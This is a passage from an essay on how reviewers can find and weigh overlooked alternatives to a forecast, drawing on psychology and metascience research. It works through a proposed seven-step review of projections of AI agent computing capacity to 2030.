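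A tendency to give every branch an equal share can't explain all of the students' error. If they had divided the failures equally, the three removed branches and "all other problems" would together have received four sevenths of the total, or 57%, on the full tree, while "all other problems" would have received 25% on a pruned tree. The gap would have been 32 points, and a weaker tendency would have produced a smaller one. The actual gaps were 33 and 38 points, even though the students' shares were far from equal. Forgetting the missing causes probably accounts for much of the difference.

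Both explanations are reasons to name a forecast's alternatives separately instead of leaving them under "other factors". But if the second is right, a reviewer can also make a possibility seem more likely by dividing it into several. Listing "growth continues" beside five ways it could stop would give stopping five-sixths of the probability before anyone considers the evidence.

The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his coauthors found that people judged a category less probable when it was described with unrepresentative examples, which support theory does not predict. A reviewer who gives a meteor strike as an example of why chip progress may slow might therefore make a slowdown seem less likely than if they had given no example.

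### Considering another outcome

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views about the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that the penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in such experiments usually find fault with the study they dislike and become more convinced of their original view. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce this bias. It fell much more when they were asked to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had been reversed.

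The alternative does not have to be the opposite outcome. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave 115 baseball fans information about the seven teams in one division and asked for the probability that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Before answering, some fans wrote an explanation of how the Expos might have won, and some of those then explained how another team might have won.

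| Task before the estimate | Probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Explain an Expos win | 69% |
| Also explain a Cardinals win | 45% |
| Also explain a Cubs win | 51% |
| Also explain a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| Also explain a Marlins win | 64% |

Imagining an Expos win added 23 points, and explaining a win by any plausible rival removed most or all of that increase. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, hardly reduced it. The alternatives in titotal's critique of *AI 2027* are probably plausible enough to help, since each of the six came with a story that a reader could believe.

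The remedy restored the estimates people would have made without the exercise, but those estimates weren't necessarily accurate. The fans who explained nothing ranked the Phillies, who went on to win the division, slightly above the Expos on average. If they gave the Phillies at least the 46% they gave the Expos, they had no more than 8% left for the other five teams, so their probabilities may well have added up to more than 100%.

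In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining the same outcome again with a different margin of victory also removed the bias. The second explanation seems to work partly by interrupting the first, whether or not it is a good alternative. So a forecaster who becomes less confident after writing one paragraph about a slower trend may not have found the right slower trend.

Asking people to list more alternatives can make those alternatives seem less likely. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won and were then asked to list either two or ten ways the war might have ended differently. Students who didn't know the result gave either side about a 55% chance. Those asked for two ways gave the losing side 45%, and those asked for ten gave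 it 24%.

The students asked for ten managed fewer than seven on average. In a second experiment, those asked for ten rated the task as hard, and the harder they found it, the more inevitable they thought the result. They apparently concluded that there couldn't be many other outcomes if they were so hard to think of. In an earlier experiment on a different judgement, people stopped drawing this kind of conclusion when they could blame the difficulty on distracting music. A reviewer who struggles to reach a quota of ten alternatives might similarly trust the original forecast more, even though the quota caused the difficulty.

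Reviewing such work, Schwarz (2007) concludes more broadly that greater effort helps only people who already have a suitable strategy. Studies outside the usual student samples are somewhat encouraging. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a number they had been given if they then listed arguments against it. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that training against bias improved decisions in a later business case, apparently because it made people less inclined to look only for evidence that confirmed their first idea. But none of these experiments asked anyone to forecast a trend decades ahead, where the missing possibility may be one that nobody involved knows about.

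### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that leading scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of. In these cases, a theory that nobody had thought of at the time later turned out to fit the same evidence at least as well.

One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child, so that the parent's body causes the child's. He does not seem to have considered that the two might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, as Francis Galton soon proposed. Unlike the students with the pruned tree, Darwin did not already know the missing alternative, so a reminder could not have helped him.

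Michael Devitt, another philosopher, replied that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to how often today's scientists miss alternative theories. Stanford answered that peer review and competition for grants may have made science more conservative, leaving fewer people free to explore unlikely theories. Both may be right, since better instruments can help scientists rule out bad theories without helping them come up with good ones.

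Stanford's argument applies more directly to rival abstractions than to hidden alternatives, because looking for another way to apply the same abstraction to the future usually takes less imagination than inventing a theory of heredity. It is often harder to give a known possibility enough weight, as with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress.

Language models can easily suggest more alternatives, but many will be duplicates. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and found that only about 200 per topic, or 5%, were distinct. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the best of them as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and the ratings of the model's ideas fell more. Current models are far stronger than the one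 in these studies, so the 5% figure is out of date. Still, a reviewer who asks a model for alternatives should remove the duplicates before judging the list thorough.

### Many analysts, one dataset

An older way to find missing alternatives is to ask other people. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Each team chose its own method. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

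The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and the ratings they gave one another's methods did not explain much of the spread in their answers. Each team could have published a paper that looked sound, and someone who read only that paper would not have known about the other 28 answers.

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl objected in 2021 that the question was ambiguous. One team might compare all dark-skinned and light-skinned players, while another compared only players in the same position. If dark-skinned players more often play in positions that attract red cards, the two teams could get different answers and both be correct. Auspurg and Brüderl found much less disagreement once they specified a single question. Counting alternative projections has the same problem when nobody has specified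 what question the projections are meant to answer.

Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced over 1,200 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Breznau's group recorded every decision it could identify in the teams' work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

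Critics pointed out that nearly all the estimates were small. Someone who wanted to know whether immigration would transform the welfare state would have got much the same answer from almost every team. Borjas and Breznau (2024) later found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects and teams against it more negative ones. If so, recruiting more analysts helps most when they start with different opinions.

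A single dataset might be unusually troublesome, so Balazs Aczel, Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each of 100 social science studies. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found nearly the same effect size. That share rose to 57% when the researchers made the tolerance four times as wide. Most of the disagreement was about the size of the effect, and only about 2% of reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction.

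### Running every defensible analysis

One team can produce much of this variation by itself. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, the researcher lists the reasonable options at each step of preparing the data, runs the analysis on every combination and reports all the results. Steegen's team applied it to two studies claiming that women's religious and political attitudes vary with their menstrual cycle. The original researchers had to decide how to estimate the fertile days, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen's team found 120 ways to prepare the data from one study and 210 for the other, and several of the reported effects were significant in some versions but far from significant in others.

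Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020) added a way to test the whole set of reasonable analyses together. Their specification curve plots the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the choices that produced each one. They applied it to a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, few found a significant effect. To check whether those few could be due to chance, a researcher can shuffle the names among the storms many times, rerun all the analyses each time, and count how often the shuffled data produce at least as many significant results.

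Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad (2021) warned that a multiverse can mix good analyses with bad ones. They would combine options freely only when they have good reason to think the options equivalent. If theory shows that one option is better, including the other adds wrong answers. Suppose an analysis has eight yes-or-no choices, which give 256 versions, and one option is a mistake in three of those choices. Only an eighth of the versions, or 32, are sound. If those 32 all find an effect and the other 224 don't, the curve will look like strong evidence against a real effect.

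Like a Rashomon set, the plot depends on what its builder includes, but it is still useful because a critic can see exactly which choice to dispute. A forecaster could draw a similar curve of projected dates, but the shuffling test would not work there, because reanalysing the record can't distinguish between forward applications that agree on all of it.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have an older procedure for the same problem, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every hypothesis and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

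In the chair example, four years of doubling output would drop out of the table because they fit both continued hiring and a hiring stop, while a thin order book would stay. This addresses people's tendency to test one hypothesis at a time instead of comparing it with others, which Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe.

Trials of the full procedure have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience of analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared analysts newly trained in the method with colleagues from the same intake who had not been. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Both groups also gave different probabilities when the researchers unpacked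 a hypothesis, as the doctors had. In a 2019 paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported that trained analysts did not follow all the steps, which may partly explain the poor results.

Mandel's team adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61% and did more for accuracy than the training. The task supplied all the hypotheses in advance, so the trial is good evidence that the method taught in the training doesn't help people weigh a complete list, but it didn't test whether writing out the table would help them notice a missing hypothesis.

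## A procedure for reviewing projections

The seven steps below are a new proposal for reviewing a forecast. Nobody has tested them together, though several come from methods that have been tested separately, such as hindcasting. The steps don't check the forecaster's abstraction, so a reviewer who doubts it will need other methods.

### The seven steps

1. Write down the question, the date it refers to, and the tolerance within which two answers count as the same. The number of projections depends on all three, so a reviewer who chooses them last can get almost any count.

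2. State the abstraction in a sentence, and say exactly which part of it past data have tested. The workshop's accounts test output per worker, for instance, but say nothing about hiring. Readers can easily mistake good evidence for the tested part for evidence about the rest.

3. Go through the six kinds of choice (driving variable, measured quantity, functional form, range of validity, threshold and correspondence) and write at least one alternative for each kind that applies. Someone who has not seen the forecaster's answer should draft the list, because people shown an incomplete list, like the mechanics with the pruned fault tree, tend to overlook what is missing.

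4. Strike out any alternative that fails on past data held back from the fitting, or that has no stated reason behind it. The forecaster's own choice has to pass too. A curve can fit well and predict badly, and without the demand for a reason the list would never end.

5. Group the remaining alternatives by the answer they give. Ten routes to the same answer don't make a forecast any less certain.

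6. Name an observation that would separate the groups, and say when it will come. Readers then know when to look again, and whether the news will arrive in time to be useful.

7. Publish the list with a probability for each group, or explain why there are none. People tend to give every item on a list a similar share, so they may read a bare list as a set of equal chances.

### Two growth rates for the same chips

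Epoch AI's estimates from late 2026 are a good test case for this procedure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

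If a forecaster extends the 4.6-fold annual growth rate for agents from mid-2026 to mid-2030, capacity grows by a factor of 4.6^4, or about 450. Extending the 2.5-fold annual rate for computing power instead gives 2.5^4, or about 39. Epoch AI makes neither forecast, and it expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

Suppose a tax office is deciding whether to rebuild its online services to cope with 100 times as many agents. For step 1, it asks whether the world's capacity to run agents will be at least 100 times as large in mid-2030 as in mid-2026. If it needs a number, it will treat answers within a factor of three as the same.

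The question also has to be specific about which agents count. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Switching to cheaper models could therefore multiply the number of agents without any more chips, so the review keeps the model and the type of task fixed.

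The type of task affects the current level of token production more than its growth rate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, could produce 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests but only 500 million in reply to very long ones. It projects that both figures will grow 3.4-fold a year.

### What the record tests

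The abstraction for step 2 is that capacity grows by a constant factor each year. Sales of computing power since 2024 give it some support. The figure for agents covers only one year, so it can't show that growth is steady.

The two rates conflict less than they seem to. The 2.5-fold rate describes chips sold in each quarter, while the 4.6-fold rate describes all chips sold to date. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the total grows at that rate too. Li finds that total computing power rose 2.6-fold over the year. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.77, so each unit of computing power could run 77% more agents than a year earlier.

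This is possible because running a model takes more than arithmetic. For every token an agent writes, the chips also have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the earlier text from memory. If they do the arithmetic and move the data at the same time, the time for a batch of work is roughly

*t* = max(*t*_arithmetic, *t*_memory)

When memory is slower than arithmetic, faster memory lets the same arithmetic units serve more agents. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips on their memory and the links between chips as well as their arithmetic. But if memory catches up, arithmetic becomes the limit, and agent capacity can grow no faster than computing power.

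In May, Epoch AI estimated that memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold. It expected the slower rate to prevail in the long run. Growth of 3.4-fold a year for four years gives a 134-fold increase. For the 4.6-fold rate to last instead, each unit of computing power would have to run about ten times as many agents by 2030.

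### Money, memory and electricity

Money could replace time as the driving variable. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. For computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must therefore grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5/1.49), or nearly eightfold in four years. The five biggest builders of data centres may struggle to pay for that. Their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

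Chip makers also depend on a limited supply of high-bandwidth memory, which Li and Bye identify as the bottleneck in production. Weak demand is a less likely cause of a slowdown, since Epoch AI found signs that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year. Production is also not slowing everywhere. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of computing power in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

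These limits are a reason to consider a slowing growth rate. Growth of 4.6-fold a year is 2.2 doublings. If the number of doublings falls by a fifth each year, the next four years add about 1.8, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9 doublings, a total of 5.2, or 37-fold growth. The one-fifth figure is a guess. If the annual fall is three tenths, growth over the four years is 15-fold, and if it is one tenth, growth is 113-fold. The answer for the tax office changes at an annual fall of about 11%.

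The record is little help in choosing this number. Growth fell abruptly from sixfold to 2.5-fold, which halved the number of doublings, but the rate has since been roughly steady. Bogaart and colleagues report some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Electricity could impose a firmer limit. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will roughly double their electricity use by 2030. Epoch AI put AI's use alone at tens of gigawatts in July 2026. AI's use will probably grow faster than the data-centre total, so the calculation below assumes it grows 2.5-fold by mid-2030.

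More electricity is not the only way to run more agents, because newer chips also run more agents per megawatt:

growth in agents = growth in electricity × growth in agents per megawatt

If agents per megawatt double every two years, they quadruple by 2030, and capacity grows tenfold. For capacity to grow 39-fold, agents per megawatt would have to increase 16-fold, and for it to grow 450-fold, they would have to increase 180-fold. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, which suggests a 16-fold increase is possible, though this is the manufacturer's best result on one benchmark. Much of this gain is also already in the mid-2026 figures, because Blackwell chips, including the GB300, already make up most new spending.

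The agency's projection is a scenario, not an upper limit. Its solar forecasts were too low for years, although its projections of total energy demand held up well. A reviewer can reasonably use the 2.5-fold figure as one alternative, but can't use it to rule out the others.

Finally, the forecaster counts sold chips, some of which don't yet have a building or a grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. About 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two.

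A constant delay hardly affects the growth rate, but a lengthening delay lowers it. If the delay grew from a quarter to a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the 134-fold projection would fall to about 53-fold. This difference is within the factor-of-three tolerance, but it changes the answer for the tax office.

### The test on past data

Someone who thinks the current rate is a lull might propose a return to sixfold annual growth, which would multiply capacity by almost 1,300 in four years. A reviewer can test that rate against Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales. In the last quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold AI chips with the computing power of about 77,000 H100s. A year later the figure was about 450,000, nearly six times as many. A forecaster extrapolating that rate would have predicted about 1.7 million for the third quarter of 2024, but the estimate for that quarter is about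 830,000, so the reviewer removes sixfold growth from the list of alternatives.

The other rates can't be checked this way. Epoch AI calculated the 2.5-fold rate from the same recent quarters that a reviewer would want to test it on, and the 4.6-fold rate has no earlier year to compare with. Epoch AI notes that performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. This is a reason to distrust the 4.6-fold rate, since a year that includes such a jump makes progress look too fast. A reviewer can still keep it, because the next generation of chips might improve memory as much as this one did.

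| Forward application | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4.6-fold growth | 4.6 | 21 | 448 |
| Constant 3.4-fold growth | 3.4 | 12 | 134 |
| Constant 2.5-fold growth | 2.5 | 6.3 | 39 |
| 4.6-fold growth, slowing by a fifth each year | 3.4 | 9.0 | 37 |
| Electricity grows 2.5-fold, agents per megawatt fourfold | Depends when electricity runs short | Depends when electricity runs short | 10 |

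If answers within a factor of three count as the same, the five applications give four answers to how much capacity will grow, because constant 2.5-fold growth and the slowing rate agree. For the tax office there are only two answers, because capacity passes 100 in the two applications with growth of 3.4-fold or more but not in the other three.

The next yearly figure should be enough to tell 4.6-fold growth from 2.5-fold. If Epoch AI repeats its estimate on the same schedule, that figure will appear around November 2027. It should also include Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, which Epoch AI reports Nvidia had begun shipping but had recorded no sales from by July 2026. If Rubin brings another large gain in agents per unit of computing power, the fast projections become more plausible.

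The figure for mid-2027 can't distinguish constant 3.4-fold growth from the slowing rate, since both give 3.4 after one year. After two years they differ by only about a third. The gap would be twofold by mid-2029, but the tax office would then have only a year left. Construction offers an earlier clue. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites running in mid-2030 should be under construction by mid-2028.

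This review gives no probabilities for step 7, because the fastest rate comes from a single year and nobody has counted how often comparable growth rates have lasted for four more years. The tax office may still be able to decide whether to rebuild early. If rebuilding early costs $2 million and being unprepared would cost $20 million, it should rebuild whenever the chance of hundredfold growth is above 10%. Someone who gives constant 3.4-fold growth even a one-in-five chance can therefore decide to rebuild without estimating the probabilities of the other projections.

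### The completed form

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast under review | Capacity to run AI agents will grow 450-fold from mid-2026 to mid-2030 (an invented forecast) |
| Question | Will it grow at least 100-fold? |
| Tolerance | A factor of three, if the tax office needs a number |
| Held fixed | The model and the type of task |
| Abstraction | Capacity grows by a constant factor each year |
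| Tested by past data | Fairly steady growth in sales of computing power since 2024 |
| Not tested | Steady growth in agent capacity; enough money, memory and electricity |
| Driving variable | Time. Alternatives: spending, electricity |
| Measured quantity | Agents that all chips sold could run. Alternatives: computing power, chips actually running |
| Functional form | Constant rate. Alternative: slowing rate |
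| Range of validity | Memory keeps improving faster than arithmetic. Alternative: arithmetic becomes the limit |
| Threshold | 100-fold. Alternative: 30-fold, if the present system is weaker than the office thinks |
| Correspondence | None, since the forecast uses no analogy |
| List drafted without seeing the forecast? | No, so a second person should add to it |
| Struck out | Sixfold growth, which overestimated Nvidia's sales in late 2024 by a factor of two |
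| Answers | Yes: 448, 134. No: 39, 37, 10 |
| What decides between them | Whether each unit of computing power keeps running more agents; how fast growth slows; electricity |
| Next observation | Growth in agent capacity to mid-2027, expected around November 2027 |
| Probabilities | None, because the main rate covers only one year |

The threshold is worth rechecking. If the office's systems would fail at 30-fold growth, the projections of 37 and 39 also become reasons to rebuild, and the office would avoid that expense only if the shortage of electricity kept growth below 30-fold.

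### Objections

A hostile reviewer might use the procedure to discredit any forecast by adding alternatives until nobody believes the original. Grouping makes this harder. A sixth application that projects 45-fold growth would join the group around 39 and change neither of the tax office's answers. To have any effect, the reviewer must offer an alternative that changes an answer and give a written reason for it, which the forecaster can dispute.

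Still, reasons are easy to find, because almost any growth forecast could run into trouble with money, materials or politics, and step 4 has no rule for how good a reason must be. The reviewer can also manipulate the question. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, the five applications would give five different answers instead of four. Forecaster and reviewer should therefore agree on the question and tolerance before anyone drafts alternatives, and the reviewer should put their own favourite forecast through the same form. Even then, the procedure can't show that the forecaster chose badly, only that the conclusion depends on a choice.

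Officials may also see answers ranging from 10 to 450, conclude that nobody knows, and plan for no change. But "no change" is also a projection, and here it is a poor one. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing power sold to date. Even if sales stayed at that level, the total would be more than four times as large after sixteen more quarters. Capacity would stay the same only if companies stopped buying chips or scrapped them as fast as they bought them.

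Uncertainty about the size of the increase is not a reason to expect no increase. But it does make delay easier to defend, and an official who wants to wait can always cite the next observation on the form. The form would be harder to misuse if it also stated what the office will do in the meantime.

A Bayesian could say that listing answers is unnecessary, since the reviewer can give each application a probability and average over them. If *M*ᵢ is one of the applications, the chance that the answer is yes is

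*P*(yes) = Σ *P*(yes | *M*ᵢ) × *P*(*M*ᵢ | data)

and Bayes' rule makes each weight *P*(*M*ᵢ | data) proportional to *P*(data | *M*ᵢ) × *P*(*M*ᵢ). When two applications agree with every recorded figure equally well, *P*(data | *M*ᵢ) is the same for both. The data then leave their relative weights exactly where they were before anyone looked. The result depends on the prior weights and on which applications are in the sum, and someone has to find those applications first.

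Reporting only an average can also mislead. With equal weights, the mean of the five projections is 134 and their geometric mean is 61, so one is above 100 and the other is below it. The tax office needs the probability of passing 100, which is two in five, or 40%, if the projections are weighted equally. But adding a second version of the slowing rate would reduce that to two in six, or 33%, without any new evidence, so the reviewer has to set the weights by judging the reasons for each projection.

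Most of the Bayesian's argument still holds. Once someone has a reasonable list and weights they can defend, averaging is the right way to turn them into a decision. A reviewer who leaves out the weights leaves the choice of weights to a reader who probably knows less about chips. Agent capacity has only one year of data, which is a legitimate reason to leave the weights out, but also a reason to try again when the second year's data arrives.

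A full review can cost too much for a small decision. If it costs $20,000 and has a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a mistake, it pays for itself only if the mistake would cost more than $400,000. For smaller decisions, a reviewer could just write down the question and look for one alternative that would change the answer. In the agent example, dividing 4.6 by 2.6 took almost no time and explained most of the difference between the two headline rates.

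For many forecasts, even that much review may be more than the decision justifies. The one-in-twenty figure is also invented, because nobody has measured how long these reviews take or how often they change a decision. Reviewers may also skip steps, as trained intelligence analysts did when they used the analysis of competing hypotheses. Researchers could test the procedure by giving two groups of reviewers the same old forecasts from fields they don't know, and giving the form to only one group. They could then compare how often each group listed the alternative that came true and how many hours each group took.
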